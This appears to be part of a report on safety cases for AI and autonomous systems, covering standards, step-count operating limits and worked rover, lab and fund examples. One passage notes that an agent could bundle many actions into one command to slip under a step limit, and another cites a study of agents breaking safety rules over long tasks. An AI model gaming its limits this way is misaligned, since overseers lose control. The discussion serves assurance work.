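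### What do standards and the law require?

Several safety standards require a structured argument that an autonomous system is safe. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and in-service measurements to show whether the case's claims still hold, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The University of York's AMLAS guidance, published in 2021, explains how to build such a case for a machine-learning component. Developers first define the component's operating context, then set requirements for its performance and robustness.

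Road-vehicle standards cover operating conditions in detail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers set an acceptable level of risk and a target, such as a number of hours driven, for showing that they have met it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data and monitoring after release.

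Safety guidance mostly accounts for duration through a rate per hour or a time limit. Aviation guidance expresses the risk of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers normally calculate the chance of failure on a flight of average length and divide it by that length, so the result doesn't show whether the tenth hour is riskier than the first. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator also asks developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate.

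UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. If the car asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. The UN's 2024 guidelines on automated driving in general call for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The article doesn't require separate figures for short and long tasks, so a provider could give a single average.

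The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include managing an investment fund.

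None of these documents appears to require developers to report how accuracy changes with the number of dependent steps. A developer could still include the horizon in a UL 4600 safety case or state accuracy at several horizons under Article 15.

### Making the horizon an operating limit

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) define one for a car that parks itself. Its conditions include light, rain, fog, snow and speed, each with measurable limits. They adjust these limits using simulated drives. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the adjusted maximum speed was 43.79 km/h.

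Their list has no limit on the number of steps, but engineers could add one in the same way. For example, the inspection robot might be limited to 40 dependent steps after each independent check. Software would count the steps and stop the robot at 40 until a new check was done.

The robot also needs enough steps left to reach a safe fallback state. If returning to its dock takes six steps, it should turn back at step 34 unless it can get a check sooner.

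Only a check that can find the planner's errors should reset the count. A fixed marker at a station can confirm the robot's position, but it can't show that the robot interpreted a gas reading correctly. If the language model that made the plan rereads its own log, the count should continue.

Someone must also be able to refuse permission for the next stretch. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can leave the decision-maker with a safety case he or she doesn't really understand. They suggest testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and challenge the evidence.

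Field data can show that the horizon limit is too long. If the true rate of harmful failure were 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 1.4% chance of three or more such failures in 500 runs. An operator who sees that many should shorten the limit or stop using the system. Near misses can give an earlier warning. An operator could record how often the robot's position is wrong by more than 30 centimetres at step 40, and shorten the limit if this becomes more common.

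Field data collected under the current step limit can't show that a longer limit is safe. If the robot always stops at step 40, its runs provide no evidence about step 41. To extend the limit to 80 steps, engineers need longer runs in simulation or with a person ready to intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that test results may not remain valid after a significant change to the system. After a change of language model, the old results count only as prior evidence, and a shorter limit makes sense until new tests support the previous limit.

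### A rover, a laboratory and a fund

The table applies the claim to three hypothetical systems. The values of *H* and *x* are illustrations, not recommendations, and *c* is 95% throughout.

| | Rover | Laboratory | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task (*D*) | Drives on mapped ground within a slope limit | Mixtures of approved chemicals in small volumes | Trades in large listed shares without borrowing |
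| Longest stretch between checks (*H*) | 25 ten-metre segments | 3 rounds of experiments | 4 weekly decisions |
| Independent check | Engineers compare new images with the planned position | Staff repeat key results with a different method | A risk team reviews forecasts, holdings and losses |
| Harmful failure | The rover gets stuck or tips over | A false finding becomes the basis for later work | The fund loses more than its clients agreed to risk |
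| Limit per stretch (*x*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 |
| Clean stretches needed with no prior evidence | 2,995, or about 8 years at one a day | 149, or about 37 years at one round a month | 299, or about 23 years |
| More practical evidence | Reachability analysis for slopes and slip, plus onboard hazard detection | Experiments with known answers, run in parallel | Limits on holdings and losses, plus tests on past and simulated crises |
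| When to shorten the limit | Wheel slip exceeds the assumed maximum | Controls fail or repeated results disagree | Forecast errors or trading costs exceed the assumed range |

None of the three could rely on clean runs alone. The rover has the best alternative because engineers can model slopes and braking, though wrong assumptions about soft sand could still make the analysis misleading. The laboratory can use known answers to test whether its system accepts false findings, but it would need a separate, much lower limit for fires and toxic releases.

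The fund has the weakest evidence, since the next crisis may differ from those in the tests. Limits that don't depend on the forecasts, such as a ban on borrowing, would protect its clients better.

### Does the horizon need an agreed unit?

A critic might object that nobody can enforce a limit of 40 steps if one engineer counts a walk to a station as one step and another counts every footfall. An agent could also combine 20 actions into one command and appear to take a single step.

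Reliability engineers have long used different units for different systems. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per hour for a controller that works continuously, failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system, and the chance of a failure-free mission for a system with a natural mission length. For aircraft flight controls, they suggest a rate per flight, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing.

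An assurance case should likewise measure the horizon in units of whatever creates the risk. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts opportunities to break a safety rule, not turns of dialogue. If an agent has at least a 1% chance of breaking the rule at each opportunity, it has at least a 63% chance of doing so within 100 opportunities, whether the conversation lasts 200 turns or 2,000. Counting effects on the outside world would also prevent an agent from hiding several actions in one command.

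Some systems need two limits, such as 40 steps or one hour, whichever comes first. The step count is usable if two people who apply the written counting rule to the same log get the same number. That consistency makes the limit enforceable for one system, but it doesn't make 40 robot steps comparable with 40 laboratory steps.

### Would an independent safeguard be enough?

A planner's accuracy largely stops mattering for safety if a separate safeguard has a sound proof that it can block every dangerous action. For example, Simplex-style shields can stop a robot before a collision, so the developer can accept a less accurate planner for that hazard.

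But if the safeguard can fail, the chance of harm still depends on how often the planner proposes a dangerous action. Suppose it proposes one every 100 steps, and the safeguard misses one in 1,000 of them. The chance of harm over 1,000 steps is about 1%. If the planner proposes one every ten steps, the chance rises to 9.5%, even though the safeguard is just as reliable.

The two may also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs can still have related failures because some inputs are hard for all of them. For example, a reflective floor might mislead both the planner's camera and the camera that should detect an edge.

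The safety claim still includes the planner's accuracy over the full interval between checks for harms that no safeguard covers, such as a false finding or a gradual loss from a bad forecast.
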